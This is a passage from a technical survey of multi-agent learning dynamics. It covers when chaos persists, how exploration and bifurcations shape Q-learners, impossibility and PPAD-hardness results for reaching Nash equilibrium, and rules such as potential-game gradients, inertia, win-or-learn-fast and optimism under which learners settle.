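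Chaos can persist even when agents adjust their own step sizes, which is a natural remedy to try. *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues, 2023) examines one such rule in the two-route game. Agents keep a running average of the cost difference between the routes, weighted by their past step sizes. They take small steps when one route has been clearly better and large steps when the two look similar, and the step size always stays above a positive minimum. The paper proves that the system is still Li–Yorke chaotic when the population is large enough.

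The remedy fails because the agents move towards their largest step size, which is the least stable choice. Each day's weighted cost difference equals the change in the logarithm of the odds. The odds stay within fixed bounds, so these differences average out to zero over time. The agents therefore estimate that the routes are equally good, which leads them to increase their step size. The result does not cover step sizes that shrink to zero.

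### How exploration steadies learners

In smoothed Q-learning, an agent chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is its estimate of the action's value and T is the exploration rate. When T is low, the agent nearly always picks the action with the highest estimate, and when T is very high, it chooses almost evenly among all actions. A resting point of this process is a quantal response equilibrium, in which every agent's probabilities fit this formula given what the others do.

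The Stag Hunt game shows why a high exploration rate, T, leaves only one resting point. In the version in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020), two hunters get 3 each if both hunt stag and 1.5 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 2. When the partner hunts stag with probability y, hunting stag is worth 2.5y − 1.5 more than hunting hare. A change in y then changes the hunter's own probability of hunting stag by at most 2.5 / (4T) times as much.

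With T at 1, each hunter's response is therefore at most 0.625 times the change that caused it, and the response is smaller than the change whenever T is above 0.625. In that range there is only one resting point. If there were two, the first hunter's policy would have to differ between them by less than the second's, and the second's by less than the first's, which is impossible.

Exploration also damps rotation. In matching pennies with very small steps and exploration rate T, players near the even mixture spiral towards it, and their distance from it shrinks in proportion to e^(−Tt). Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024) state in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* that any positive exploration rate makes learning converge to a unique resting point when every linked pair of players has a zero-sum game. The chaos that Sato and colleagues found therefore disappears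 if both players explore at any constant positive rate. Outside zero-sum games, a little forgetting does not always make learners settle. Sato and Crutchfield (2003) report in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* that learners whose memories decay can show limit cycles and chaos.

For general games on a network, Hussain, Leonte and colleagues show that learning settles if each player's exploration rate is above the number of its neighbours multiplied by the most that one neighbour's switch can change the player's reward for any action. If that change is at most 1, a rate just above 2 is enough in a ring of any size, while 100 players who all affect one another would need a rate above 99 to meet this condition. The growing instability in the random games thus depends partly on the assumption that everyone interacts with everyone else.

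The exploration needed for these guarantees can reduce what agents earn. At an exploration rate T of 2, an agent with two actions picks the better one only 73% of the time, even if it earns 2 more than the other. *Beyond Strict Competition* (Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras, 2023) proves that, at a resting point, an agent with n actions could gain at most T × ln n by changing its policy alone. In the Stag Hunt with T at 1, this limit is about 0.69. The actual figure is 0.22, since each hunter averages about 1.45 and could get 1.67 by always hunting hare. The limit does not cover what agents could gain by changing together, which could raise each hunter's payoff to 3.

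### Sudden jumps between resting points

At lower exploration rates, the Stag Hunt has two stable resting points, one where the hunters mostly hunt stag and one where they mostly hunt hare. The table gives each hunter's probability of hunting stag at these points.

| Exploration rate T | Mostly-stag resting point | Mostly-hare resting point |
|---|---|---|
| **0.20** | 99% | Below 0.1% |
| **0.36** | 85% | 1.7% |
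| **0.37** | None | 1.9% |
| **1.00** | None | 35% |

Suppose the hunters start in the mostly-stag state and slowly explore more. At first their behaviour changes gradually. Just above T = 0.36, the mostly-stag resting point merges with an unstable one and both vanish (a saddle-node bifurcation). A change in T of less than 0.01 then takes the hunters from hunting stag more than 80% of the time to about 2%.

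Reducing exploration again doesn't return the hunters to stag. The mostly-hare resting point still exists at every lower rate, so the hunters stay with it as it shifts, until both always hunt hare. They now get 1.5 each instead of 3, although the exploration rate is the same as at the start. To predict the outcome, an engineer needs to know the past settings as well as the current ones.

Exploration favours hare because it brings the partner's choices closer to an even split between stag and hare. Against a partner who hunts stag half the time, hare earns 1.75 and stag earns 1.5. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that in coordination games of this type, where both players rank the two equilibria the same way, enough exploration by even one agent moves both to the safer equilibrium. This can also help the agents. In another of their games, the safer equilibrium is also the better one, and a burst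 of exploration moves agents there after they were stuck at the worse one.

They also prove that, for any number M, there is a game in which temporary exploration multiplies every agent's final payoff by at least M, and another in which it divides every payoff by at least M. If the agents disagree about which equilibrium is better, the result depends on when and how much each of them explores. The jumps occur even though smoothed Q-learners in potential games always converge when their exploration rates stay fixed.

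### Random payoffs, large steps and noise

Real games have structure that random payoff tables lack. Galla and Farmer reply that any payoff table is a possible draw from their distribution, so one can estimate its behaviour from its correlation and the learning settings. But a road network or a market may be a very unusual draw, and play does settle in some large random games, discussed later. Claims about how common chaos is, including the square-root formula, therefore depend on the random model. The rock-paper-scissors and traffic results concern specific games, so they show that chaos exists without relying on that model. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) reports that learning can be chaotic even with two players and two actions each.

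The objection about large steps applies mainly to the traffic results. Bielawski and colleagues themselves prove that slow learners converge, so a developer who controls everyone's step size can avoid this kind of chaos. But how slow is slow enough depends on the amount of traffic, which may be outside any single developer's control. Smaller steps do not remove the chaos in rock-paper-scissors or in the random games, because those models already assume very small steps, or nearly do. That chaos requires players with long memories.

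Most of these models also leave out sampling noise. A real learner tries one action and sees one payoff, while the simulated players in the random games update on exact averages. Using exact averages is reasonable if agents play many rounds between small updates. Sanders and colleagues expect noise to make unsettled behaviour more common, but they note that Galla and Farmer studied learning with and without noise and found no dramatic differences. The traffic game has infinitely many drivers, so individual randomness averages out exactly, but some would remain in a finite population.

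Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty (2023), in *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, found that players who make mistakes in learning can follow chaotic paths, but that mistakes can also suppress chaos and lead players to the equilibrium. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues note that chaos remains well defined when learning is noisy. An engineer can test for it in a simulator by running two almost identical copies of the agents with the same random draws and measuring how fast they separate.

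Whether deployed agents are in the chaotic range is a separate question. Galla and Farmer compared their settings with estimates from experiments on people and concluded that real decisions may be near or inside the chaotic range, but most of those experiments used small games. Recent work has mostly extended the theory. Bielawski and colleagues added diverse learners in 2025, and *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026) studies bifurcations and chaos among risk-sensitive learners. Automated bidders already compete in advertising auctions, and researchers have reported chaos in models of those auctions.

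## Whether any learning rule can guarantee equilibrium

None of the dozens of learning rules that researchers have proposed since the 1940s reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game. Even the updating rule that John Nash used in his 1950 proof that every game has an equilibrium can cycle. Several theorems explain part of this failure, but each applies only to rules with certain properties and leaves open whether a rule without them could succeed.

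### Rules that ignore the other players' payoffs

A learning dynamic is uncoupled if each player's updates may depend on that player's own payoffs and on what everyone is currently doing, but not on the other players' payoff functions. Fictitious play, gradient learning and the replicator dynamic are all uncoupled. Trading or pricing agents that belong to competing firms will usually be uncoupled too, because each firm keeps its objectives private.

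*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no uncoupled dynamic in a broad class converges to equilibrium in every game, even when only games with a single equilibrium are considered. In this class, the dynamics are deterministic and run in continuous time, and each player's policy changes at a rate that is a smooth function of the current joint policy. The theorem also assumes that every eigenvalue of the Jacobian of the players' updates has a negative real part at the equilibrium, so that small deviations die out exponentially.

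The impossibility also holds for players who are not trying to earn more. Earlier impossibility results, starting with Shapley's game, covered rules that respond to the current state in ways that roughly improve a player's payoff. Hart and Mas-Colell show that the obstacle is players' lack of information about each other's payoffs. If they could use that information, each could work out the equilibrium and move straight towards it.

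The proof uses Jordan's ring game, in which three players, A, B and C, each show heads or tails and win 1 by differing from the player on their left. A is on B's left. At the only equilibrium, all three show heads half the time. If B's prize for showing heads next to tails rises to 1.1, its prize for showing tails next to heads stays at 1. B is then indifferent between heads and tails only if A shows heads with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 0.524. At the new equilibrium, A shows heads with that probability, and B and C still show heads half the time.

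A rule that converges in the new game must keep every player's policy fixed at this point. A's payoffs are the same in both games, and A cannot use B's payoffs. A's policy must therefore also stay fixed in the original game when A shows heads with probability 0.524 and the others mix evenly. The same is true for every probability near one half, because each is A's equilibrium policy for some prize to B. So when only A has moved away from one half, its rule does not move it back.

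The same argument applies to B and C, so all three diagonal entries of the Jacobian are zero at the original equilibrium. The diagonal entries of a matrix add up to the sum of its eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues here sum to zero and cannot all have negative real parts, as the stability condition requires. Therefore, no uncoupled rule can both meet that condition in this game and converge in all the games close to it.

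Hart and Mas-Colell also give an example with two players, who each choose a point in a disc. Each wants to match a function of the other's point, and near the centre this function doubles the distance from the centre. The only equilibrium is for both to choose the centre. Because a player cannot tell whether the other has any reason to move, its rule must lead it to its best response whenever the other stays put. Near the centre, each player therefore moves towards a point twice as far out as the other's, and from some starting points there they push each other outwards.

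Despite the theorem, uncoupled rules can converge to the set of correlated equilibria, which rely on a shared signal. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, half-seriously, a "Coordination Conservation Law" under which some coordination must be present in either the equilibrium concept or the learning process. Uncoupled rules can also reach Nash equilibria in special families of games. If players know they are in a two-player zero-sum game, for example, each knows that the other's payoff is the negative of its own, so an uncoupled rule lacks no information about payoffs.

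### Random search with memory

Players can also get around the theorem by randomising. They could try joint actions at random until they hit an equilibrium, and then stop. But no player can recognise an equilibrium alone, because each knows only whether its own action is a best response. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) examines how much memory the players need to solve this problem. In its model, the players act in rounds, see everyone's past actions and know only their own payoffs.

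The simplest target is a pure equilibrium, in which nobody randomises. If players remember only the latest round, no uncoupled rule that stays the same over time can guarantee reaching a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. A player whose action is already a best response must repeat it, because the others may also be playing best responses, which would make the current actions an equilibrium. In one three-player example, the players never reach the pure equilibrium because it requires all three to switch to a new action, but only one is free to move at a time.

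One more round of memory is enough to guarantee that players reach a pure equilibrium, if the game has one. Under the rule that Hart and Mas-Colell propose, a player repeats its action if everyone played the same actions in the last two rounds and its own was a best response. Otherwise, it picks an action at random. Once the players repeat a pure equilibrium, they all keep playing it forever. If they repeat anything else, at least one player is not best responding, so it picks at random again. From any situation, the players have some chance of repeating an equilibrium within a few rounds, so they eventually do so with probability 1.

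The search can take a very long time because the players find the equilibrium by chance. Suppose ten players have two actions each and the game has one pure equilibrium. There are 1,024 joint actions, and the players must normally hit the right one twice in a row, which takes about a million rounds on average. With twenty players, it takes about a trillion rounds.

Searching for a mixed equilibrium is even slower. The players look for a block of K rounds in which the frequencies of their actions form an approximate equilibrium. They keep repeating a block once they have played it twice in a row and each player's frequencies are an approximate best response to the other players' frequencies. K must be large enough to work for every game with payoffs of a given size. For two players with two actions each and payoffs between −1 and 1, a K of 40 is enough if an approximate equilibrium can leave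 a player able to gain up to 0.2 by deviating. But the chance that 40 random rounds exactly repeat the previous 40 is about 1 in 10^24.

Even after this search succeeds, only the long-run frequencies are close to equilibrium. The players repeat the same block of actions forever, which an observant opponent could exploit. Remembering a fixed number of past rounds is not enough to make the current probabilities converge as well. Hart and Mas-Colell show that the players can achieve this with a finite memory that can store things other than the latest actions.

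Dean Foster and Peyton Young had already designed an uncoupled rule that keeps players close to equilibrium most of the time, but Hart and Mas-Colell note that these players still leave the neighbourhood of equilibrium infinitely often. Foster and Young's later method, regret testing, does not require players to know they have opponents. A player keeps its policy while no alternative seems much better, and otherwise draws a new one at random. Fabrizio Germano and Gábor Lugosi then studied versions of regret testing that converge.

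Regret testing is slow for a similar reason. If each of ten players must draw a probability within 0.05 of its equilibrium value, all ten succeed together about once in 10 billion draws. A firm using such a method would also have to let its agents follow arbitrary policies throughout the search.

### A game whose equilibria form a loop

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) drops the restriction to uncoupled rules, so players can use each other's payoffs and coordinate their updates in any way. The rule must still be deterministic and continuous, and it can depend only on the current joint policy. This excludes random search and rules that use the history of play.

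They use a game that Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens introduced in 1986, in which each player has three actions. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Centre** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine cells are equilibria. The players can move from top-left to top-right, centre-right, centre-middle, bottom-middle, bottom-left and back to top-left. At each step, one player changes its action without changing its own payoff. Every mixture of two neighbouring cells on this route is also an equilibrium, so the game's equilibria form a loop with six sides.

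Milionis and colleagues prove that no rule of this type can have exactly these equilibria as its recurrent points. They count a joint policy as recurrent if the learners could return to it with the help of arbitrarily small nudges along the way, so every resting point and every point on a cycle is recurrent. Under any such rule, therefore, either some joint policies that are not equilibria are recurrent, or the players abandon some of the equilibria.

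The reason is topological, since the space of all joint policies is a solid shape with no holes, whereas the loop surrounds a hole. If the loop were the only recurrent set, the learners would approach it from every starting point, and the rule would squeeze the whole shape into a thin ring around the loop. A continuous motion cannot do this, just as nobody can pull a drum's skin onto its rim without tearing it. So either some learners that start on or near the loop move away from it, at least for a while, or some starting points never lead to it.

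Milionis and colleagues extend the result to approximate equilibria, where no player can gain more than ε by deviating. If payoffs are scaled between 0 and 1 and ε is no more than about 0.09, the approximate equilibria form a thick ring around the loop, so the same argument applies. The ring keeps its hole when the payoffs change slightly, so this extended result also holds for games with payoffs close to those of the original.

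Players in those games may still be able to get close to an equilibrium. The extended theorem rules out only learning rules whose recurrent points include every approximate equilibrium and no other points. For almost all nearby games, Milionis and colleagues describe a rule that leads to an exact equilibrium from every starting point.

### Convergent rules that are hard to compute

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), two of whom also worked on the original theorem, point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that the topological result is narrow. Its game is degenerate, meaning that it relies on exact ties between payoffs. Almost any small change to the payoff table breaks the ties that the loop depends on, and almost all games are non-degenerate.

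The theorem also uses a strict definition of convergence. Some measure of progress must fall whenever the players are not at an equilibrium, and it must have the same value at all equilibria that are connected to one another. The rule therefore cannot favour one part of the loop over another. Without this requirement, even this game has a simple rule that works, which is to choose one equilibrium, such as top–left, and move straight towards it from everywhere.

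This rule always converges, but it is a poor model of learning because somebody has to find the equilibrium first. Biggar and colleagues therefore ask whether a convergent rule can be locally tractable, meaning that a computer can work out each step in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game.

The difficulty of finding a Nash equilibrium is measured with a class of problems called PPAD, which contains the problems that can be efficiently translated into finding one. Every problem in PPAD has a solution, and a proposed solution is easy to check. In a typical example, a short program describes a huge network of one-way paths by giving the neighbours of any point. Given one end of a path, the task is to find another end. Another end must exist, but if each point's name has 100 binary digits, the path could pass through up to 2^100 points.

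Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, even with two players. This means that an efficient algorithm for it would solve every problem in PPAD efficiently, making PPAD equal to P, the class of problems that computers can solve efficiently. Most researchers think the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

Computing even one step of the straight-line rule is as hard as finding an equilibrium. The step gives the direction of a line that must contain an equilibrium, and Biggar and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for finding any equilibria on a given line. An efficient way to compute the step would therefore also give an efficient way to find an equilibrium.

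They also construct a more complicated rule for non-degenerate games, which have an odd number of equilibria. The rule cuts the space of joint policies into slices and steers the players towards a different equilibrium in each, with smooth transitions between slices. If a game has only one equilibrium, every step points straight at it. If it has several, the transitions bend the paths, so a step from a random starting point almost never points straight at an equilibrium. A single step would therefore show whether the equilibrium is unique, and researchers believe no efficient algorithm can determine that.

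Biggar and colleagues propose that the same obstacle applies to every convergent rule. Their Impossibility Conjecture states that if a locally tractable rule converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, then P = PPAD. They have proved the weaker statement that no such rule can also have an efficiently computable measure of progress unless PPAD equals the smaller class CLS, and most researchers doubt that it does.

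The conjecture is still unproved. It is hard to prove because a rule whose steps are easy to compute might need exponentially many of them, and so might not find an equilibrium efficiently. The usual proof strategy would be to show that querying such a rule at a manageable number of points gives enough information to find an equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues show that this strategy fails if P and PPAD differ. An adversary can answer every query with a tiny step of the rule from Nash's proof, which anyone could compute without help, and still extend those answers to a rule that converges everywhere.

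They regard the conjecture as very plausible, mainly because decades of searching have produced no counterexample. They also suggest predicting where learners will go instead of assuming that they reach an equilibrium. They propose describing a game by the attractors of its replicator dynamic, and they conjecture, also without proof, that an efficient algorithm can find those attractors in any game.

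### Weaker equilibria in games with states

In repeated matrix games, learners can avoid these difficulties by using efficient no-regret rules and accepting a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is weaker than a Nash equilibrium. But in Markov games, even a coarse correlated equilibrium can be as hard to find as a Nash equilibrium.

*The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* proves that computing a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard. In such an equilibrium, the probabilities of joint actions depend only on the current state. The problem is hard even with two players who take turns, a fixed margin of error and a discount factor of 1/2. That discount factor corresponds to a game that lasts two steps on average, so the difficulty does not come from long-term planning.

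When players take turns, only one acts in each state, so there are no simultaneous actions to coordinate. Correlation then offers no advantage, and a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is effectively a Nash equilibrium. The proof uses the players' probabilities to carry out calculations. As in the keep-or-send game, the rewards determine these probabilities. The proof sets the rewards and transitions so that the probability in one state must be approximately a chosen function of the probabilities in others. Linking many such states produces a game whose equilibria solve a PPAD-hard problem.

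This result requires that, whatever the starting state, no player could gain much by deviating. If this condition only has to hold on average over the starting states, the proof needs either a margin of error that shrinks as the number of states grows or an extra conjecture.

The problem becomes easier if policies can also depend on the number of steps played. If the game is known, a computer can start at the last step, solve each state as a matrix game and work backwards. If the players do not know the game, *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* gives a learning algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the game. The players can run it largely independently, but they need a shared source of random numbers.

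The algorithm may still be impractical despite this polynomial growth. The bound on the number of practice games is proportional to the tenth power of the game's length and the third power of the number of states. With ten steps, ten states, two actions per player and a margin of error of 0.1, the bound is about 2 × 10^16 games, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The algorithm may need far fewer games than this, but the bound does not guarantee that learning will finish in a reasonable time.

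### No-regret learning in games with states

An agent might not need to know about equilibria if it could keep its own regret low. In a Markov game, regret compares the agent's return with that of the best single policy in hindsight, which may react to everything that has happened in the current episode (one complete run of the game). *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) examines whether all agents can achieve low regret by running the same efficient algorithm independently. It does not require the algorithm to achieve low regret against arbitrary opponents, a goal researchers already knew to be intractable.

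They prove that no efficient algorithm can do this in general, even if its designer knows the whole game. For two players whose own policies depend only on the current state and step, the proof assumes that P and PPAD differ. For three players, the result also covers policies that react to the past, under a slightly stronger assumption that rules out efficient randomised algorithms too.

To see why, suppose the agents repeat a matrix game many times within each episode of a Markov game. Over 1,000 episodes, they use at most 1,000 joint policies. An agent could instead follow a policy of watching the others' first moves in each episode, inferring which of the 1,000 they are probably using, and playing a best response for the rest of the episode. If no agent would gain much by switching to such a policy, some of the agents' joint policies must be close to a Nash equilibrium of the matrix game.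 An efficient no-regret algorithm would therefore provide an efficient way to find Nash equilibria. This argument does not apply to an ordinary matrix game, where each agent only has to do as well as the best fixed action, which cannot react to the others.

If nobody knows the game in advance, agents may need too many episodes as well as too much computation. Foster and colleagues show that the number of episodes required can grow exponentially with the number of players, and this result does not depend on any unproved assumption. With a small, fixed number of players, the agents can learn the rules of the game from a manageable number of episodes, although the computation can still be hard.

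Central control does not help, because the proofs also apply when a single program chooses every agent's policy, as long as the agents randomise independently within each episode. Foster and colleagues cite an algorithm that achieves low regret against a less demanding benchmark, policies that depend only on the current state. They also cite methods in which the agents learn separately and then use shared random numbers to play a coarse correlated equilibrium.

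### Applying the theorems to a deployed system

The theorems show that every rule of a certain type fails in some game, but a deployed system faces one game, or at most a limited range of them. For example, two gradient learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma are uncoupled, yet they settle on mutual defection every time. Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem does not imply that a given pair of pricing agents will cycle, because it covers rules that must work across a whole family of games.

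The hardness results describe how the computation needed to find an equilibrium grows with the size of the game in the worst case. If two firms each choose among ten prices, the payoff table has 100 cells, and a computer can normally find an equilibrium quickly. A larger system may also have a structure that makes its equilibria easy to find. Even if a system contains a hard problem, the theorems do not predict how its agents will behave. They might cycle, settle on a joint policy that is not an equilibrium, or approach an equilibrium too slowly for anyone to notice.

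The results are more useful for checking a developer's claims. Suppose a company claims its agents will reach a Nash equilibrium in any market. If the agents follow a smooth, deterministic rule based on the current joint policy and do not use their competitors' payoffs, Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem rules out the robust convergence that such a claim normally implies. If the agents search at random, the company should say how long the search takes and what the agents do in the meantime. If they compute an equilibrium from everyone's payoffs, the company should explain where it gets those payoffs and how large a game the method can handle.

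The company could instead limit its claim to markets where learners are known to settle. It would then need evidence that its own market is one of them, including evidence about the payoffs of other firms' agents. The company may be unable to observe those payoffs, and the other firms can change them after release.

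## Conditions and methods under which learners settle

Learners settle most reliably in potential games, where every agent's gain from changing its own policy equals the change in one shared function. In other games, convergence depends more on the learning rule. Researchers have designed several rules that remove the cycles of ordinary gradient learning, but these usually work only if every agent follows the same rule.

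### Potential games

Suppose four drivers each choose between two routes. The narrow route takes 10 minutes multiplied by the number of drivers on it, so three drivers would need 30 minutes each. The wide route always takes 45 minutes. The shared function, called the potential, adds up travel times as if the drivers had joined their routes one at a time. With three drivers on the narrow route and one on the wide route, the potential is 10 + 20 + 30 + 45 = 105.

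| Drivers on the narrow route | Time on the narrow route | Potential | Total travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | – | 180 | 180 |
| **1** | 10 | 145 | 145 |
| **2** | 20 | 120 | 130 |
| **3** | 30 | 105 | 135 |
| **4** | 40 | 100 | 160 |

Whenever a driver changes route, the potential changes by exactly as much as that driver's own travel time. For instance, the third driver to join the narrow route shortens the trip from 45 minutes to 30, and the potential falls from 120 to 105. If drivers switch one at a time, and only to save time, every switch lowers the potential. They can't return to an earlier arrangement, because its potential was higher, so they must eventually run out of new ones. They stop when all four are on the narrow route, which is the only equilibrium.

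The drivers don't need to know the potential or care about each other's journeys. But the argument holds only if they switch one at a time or adjust in small steps. The earlier traffic game also had a potential, but its drivers overshot the equilibrium because they all reacted strongly at once.

Gradient learners also settle in potential games. Each agent's expected return equals the potential plus a term that depends only on the other agents' policies, so the gradient of its return with respect to its own policy is also the gradient of the potential. Agents that follow their own gradients are therefore all climbing the same function, and the single-agent argument against cycles applies. With travel times, the potential changes sign, because shorter times mean higher rewards.

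### Potential games with states

*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to games with states. In a Markov potential game, the shared function, or potential, tracks expected discounted returns instead of the payoffs from one round. If one agent changes its policy, its return and the potential change by the same amount, whatever the starting state.

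A game can fail this test even if every one of its states is a potential game, as the keep-or-send game does. Only one player acts in each state, so that player's reward can serve as the state's potential. But Leonardos and colleagues prove that every Markov potential game has an equilibrium in deterministic policies, and keep-or-send has none. The game fails the test because a player's action also determines the next state. If actions do not affect the transitions and every state is a potential game, the whole game is a Markov potential game. Conversely, some Markov potential games contain states in which the agents' immediate interests are exactly opposed.

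If all agents in a Markov potential game run policy gradient on their own returns, they reach a joint policy from which no agent can gain more than ε by deviating. This takes at most a number of updates proportional to 1/ε². The agents' separate updates amount to gradient ascent on the potential. As in linear-quadratic games, a gradient close to zero means that an agent's policy is close to a best response, so the ascent can level off only near an equilibrium.

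The bound is much weaker, proportional to 1/ε⁶, for agents that estimate gradients from samples. These agents must also keep exploring so that their estimates do not become too noisy. Making ε ten times smaller multiplies the bound by 100 with exact gradients and by a million with estimated ones.

Natural policy gradient is often faster. It measures the size of a step by the change in the agent's action probabilities rather than in the underlying parameters. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) proves last-iterate convergence to an equilibrium when the step size is fixed and small enough. *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reduces the number of updates to the order of 1/ε, the same as for a single agent. Its analysis assumes agents can evaluate their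 policies exactly.

### Random games with many players

Potential games are a small class, but learners can also settle in games that contain cycles. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) studies a graph of joint actions in which each arrow represents one player's switch to a best response. A pure equilibrium is a joint action that no arrow leaves. The paper calls a game connected if it has a pure equilibrium and if a path of arrows leads to every pure equilibrium from every joint action that is not one.

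If every possible ranking of outcomes is counted equally and ties are excluded, about 63% of large games have a pure equilibrium. Among those games, the share that is not connected shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows, provided that players far outnumber the actions each one has. In simulations, the pattern already appeared with relatively few players and actions.

In a connected game, a simple rule reaches a pure equilibrium. In each round, every player either switches to a best response to the latest actions or, with some fixed probability, repeats its own last action, which is called inertia. Suppose two agents who earn a reward only for matching start with different actions. If both always best respond, they swap actions every round and never match. With a one-half chance of repeating, each round has a one-half chance that exactly one agent switches, and once that happens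 they match from then on. Inertia gives players some chance of following any path of arrows, so they eventually follow one to a pure equilibrium.

Almost all of these games still contain cycles. If ten players have two actions each, there are 256 ways to fix the actions of the last eight. Each leaves a separate game between the first two, with a one-in-eight chance of containing a four-step cycle like the one in matching pennies. The chance that none of these games does is (7/8)^256, or about 1 in 700 trillion. However, the other eight players usually have best responses that lead out of the cycle. Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility result for players who remember only the latest round relies on a cycle with no such exits, and Johnston and colleagues show that such cycles are extremely rare when there are many players.

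This result need not contradict the finding of Sanders and colleagues that learning becomes less stable as players are added, because the two groups study different learning rules. In the chaotic simulations, players with long memories adjust their policies smoothly, and their starting point determines the whole path. Players with inertia choose definite actions, remember only one round and pause at random. A well-timed pause can take them out of a cycle.

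The games also differ. Galla and Farmer's games have two players with 50 actions each, whereas the connectivity theorem requires many more players than actions. The theorem also leaves out games without a pure equilibrium, and because it weights rankings equally, it does not represent the opposed interests that made chaos most common in games with many players. It shows only that play settles eventually. Johnston and colleagues expect best response with inertia to take exponential time, so a large system could run for years without settling.

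A typical random game is not a good guide to a particular market either. As Johnston and colleagues themselves point out, potential games almost never occur in this count, but they describe congestion well.

### Win or learn fast

Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso proposed a rule called "win or learn fast" for gradient learners. Under this rule, an agent takes small steps while winning and larger ones while losing. It is winning if its current policy earns more than an equilibrium policy would against the opponent's current policy.

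As before, let x and y be the amounts by which the row and column players' probabilities of heads exceed one half in matching pennies. The row player is winning when x and y have the same sign, and the column player is winning when the signs differ. The winner's probability of heads moves away from one half while the loser's moves back towards it, so slowing the winner and speeding up the loser pulls both players towards the equilibrium. If players take steps twice as large when losing as when winning, and all steps are very small, each lap around the equilibrium divides their distance from it by four.

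Finite steps still push the players outwards, but this effect can be much weaker than the rule's inward effect. With step sizes of 0.005 for the winner and 0.01 for the loser, finite steps add about 9% to the distance per lap, while the rule removes 75%.

Bowling and Veloso proved that if both players use the rule with very small steps, their current policies converge to an equilibrium in every repeated game with two players and two actions. In this proof, an agent needs to know an equilibrium policy to tell whether it is winning. Their practical version instead compares the agent's current policy with its own average past policy. *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2021) describes the evidence for this version in games with states as simulation studies.

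### Learners on separate timescales

Learners can also settle when they learn at different fixed speeds. Suppose the column player in matching pennies learns so quickly that it always plays a best response. The row player then earns −|2p − 1|, where p is its probability of heads. This payoff has a single peak at p = 1/2, so the row player can climb to it as if it were learning alone. The same idea works in other two-player zero-sum games because a policy with the best worst-case payoff is an equilibrium policy. Yongacoglu and colleagues cite a proof that, in zero-sum Markov games played in episodes, the policies approach an approximate equilibrium if one player learns quickly and the other slowly.

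Competing firms may not want these roles. In the example, the slow player loses on average until it reaches the even mixture. The fast player's policy may also keep changing, because its best response jumps from tails to heads whenever p falls below one half.

Each agent can instead learn at two speeds, keeping its policy fixed long enough to estimate its Q-values accurately before it considers a change. But the estimates are accurate only if the other agents keep their policies fixed during the same period, so earlier proofs required all agents to update on a shared schedule. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2023) removes this requirement in weakly acyclic games, where agents can reach an equilibrium from any deterministic joint policy through a series of best responses.

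In one method for weakly acyclic games, agents update their Q-values with a constant step size, so they quickly discard experience that other agents' policy changes have made obsolete. The agents also have inertia, a tendency to keep their current policies, which makes it likely that all of them will sometimes do so long enough for the Q-value estimates to catch up. With suitable settings, the joint policy reaches an equilibrium with high probability. Outside weakly acyclic games, related algorithms may only reach a set of policies and keep cycling within it.

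### Optimism and regularisation in zero-sum games

An optimistic learner assumes that its gradient will change by as much as it did in the previous step. It therefore moves along twice the current gradient minus the previous one. If both players in matching pennies are optimistic and use a step size of 0.05, the squared distance from the equilibrium soon shrinks by about 4% per step, instead of growing by 4%. After 100 steps, the distance itself is about an eighth of its initial value.

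With regularisation, each player's payoff is reduced by a penalty that grows as its policy moves away from a reference policy, such as an even mixture. A constant rate of exploration has a similar effect. In matching pennies, if one player subtracts x²/2 from its payoff and the other subtracts y²/2, they spiral in to the equilibrium.

When the equilibrium differs from the reference policy, the penalty also changes where the players settle. Suppose the loser of matching pennies pays 0.6 if the row player showed heads and 1.4 if it showed tails. At equilibrium, the row player shows heads 70% of the time and the column player 50%. With the same penalties as before, the players settle at about 69% and 55%. They can reduce this error by gradually shrinking the penalty or by moving the reference policy towards their current one.

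Optimism and regularisation both give last-iterate convergence in two-player zero-sum matrix games, under suitable conditions on the step size and the penalty. Leonardos and colleagues cite a convergence result for optimistic policy gradient in zero-sum Markov games. Ozdaglar and colleagues describe rules based on fictitious play that converge in such games even when a player does not see the opponent's actions and may not know that it has an opponent.

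### Satisficing

A satisficing agent changes its policy only when it is dissatisfied, that is, when it could gain more than some margin ε by switching. Once every agent is satisfied, the joint policy is an approximate equilibrium and stops changing. Yongacoglu and colleagues ask whether agents can always reach such an equilibrium if satisfied agents must keep their current policies.

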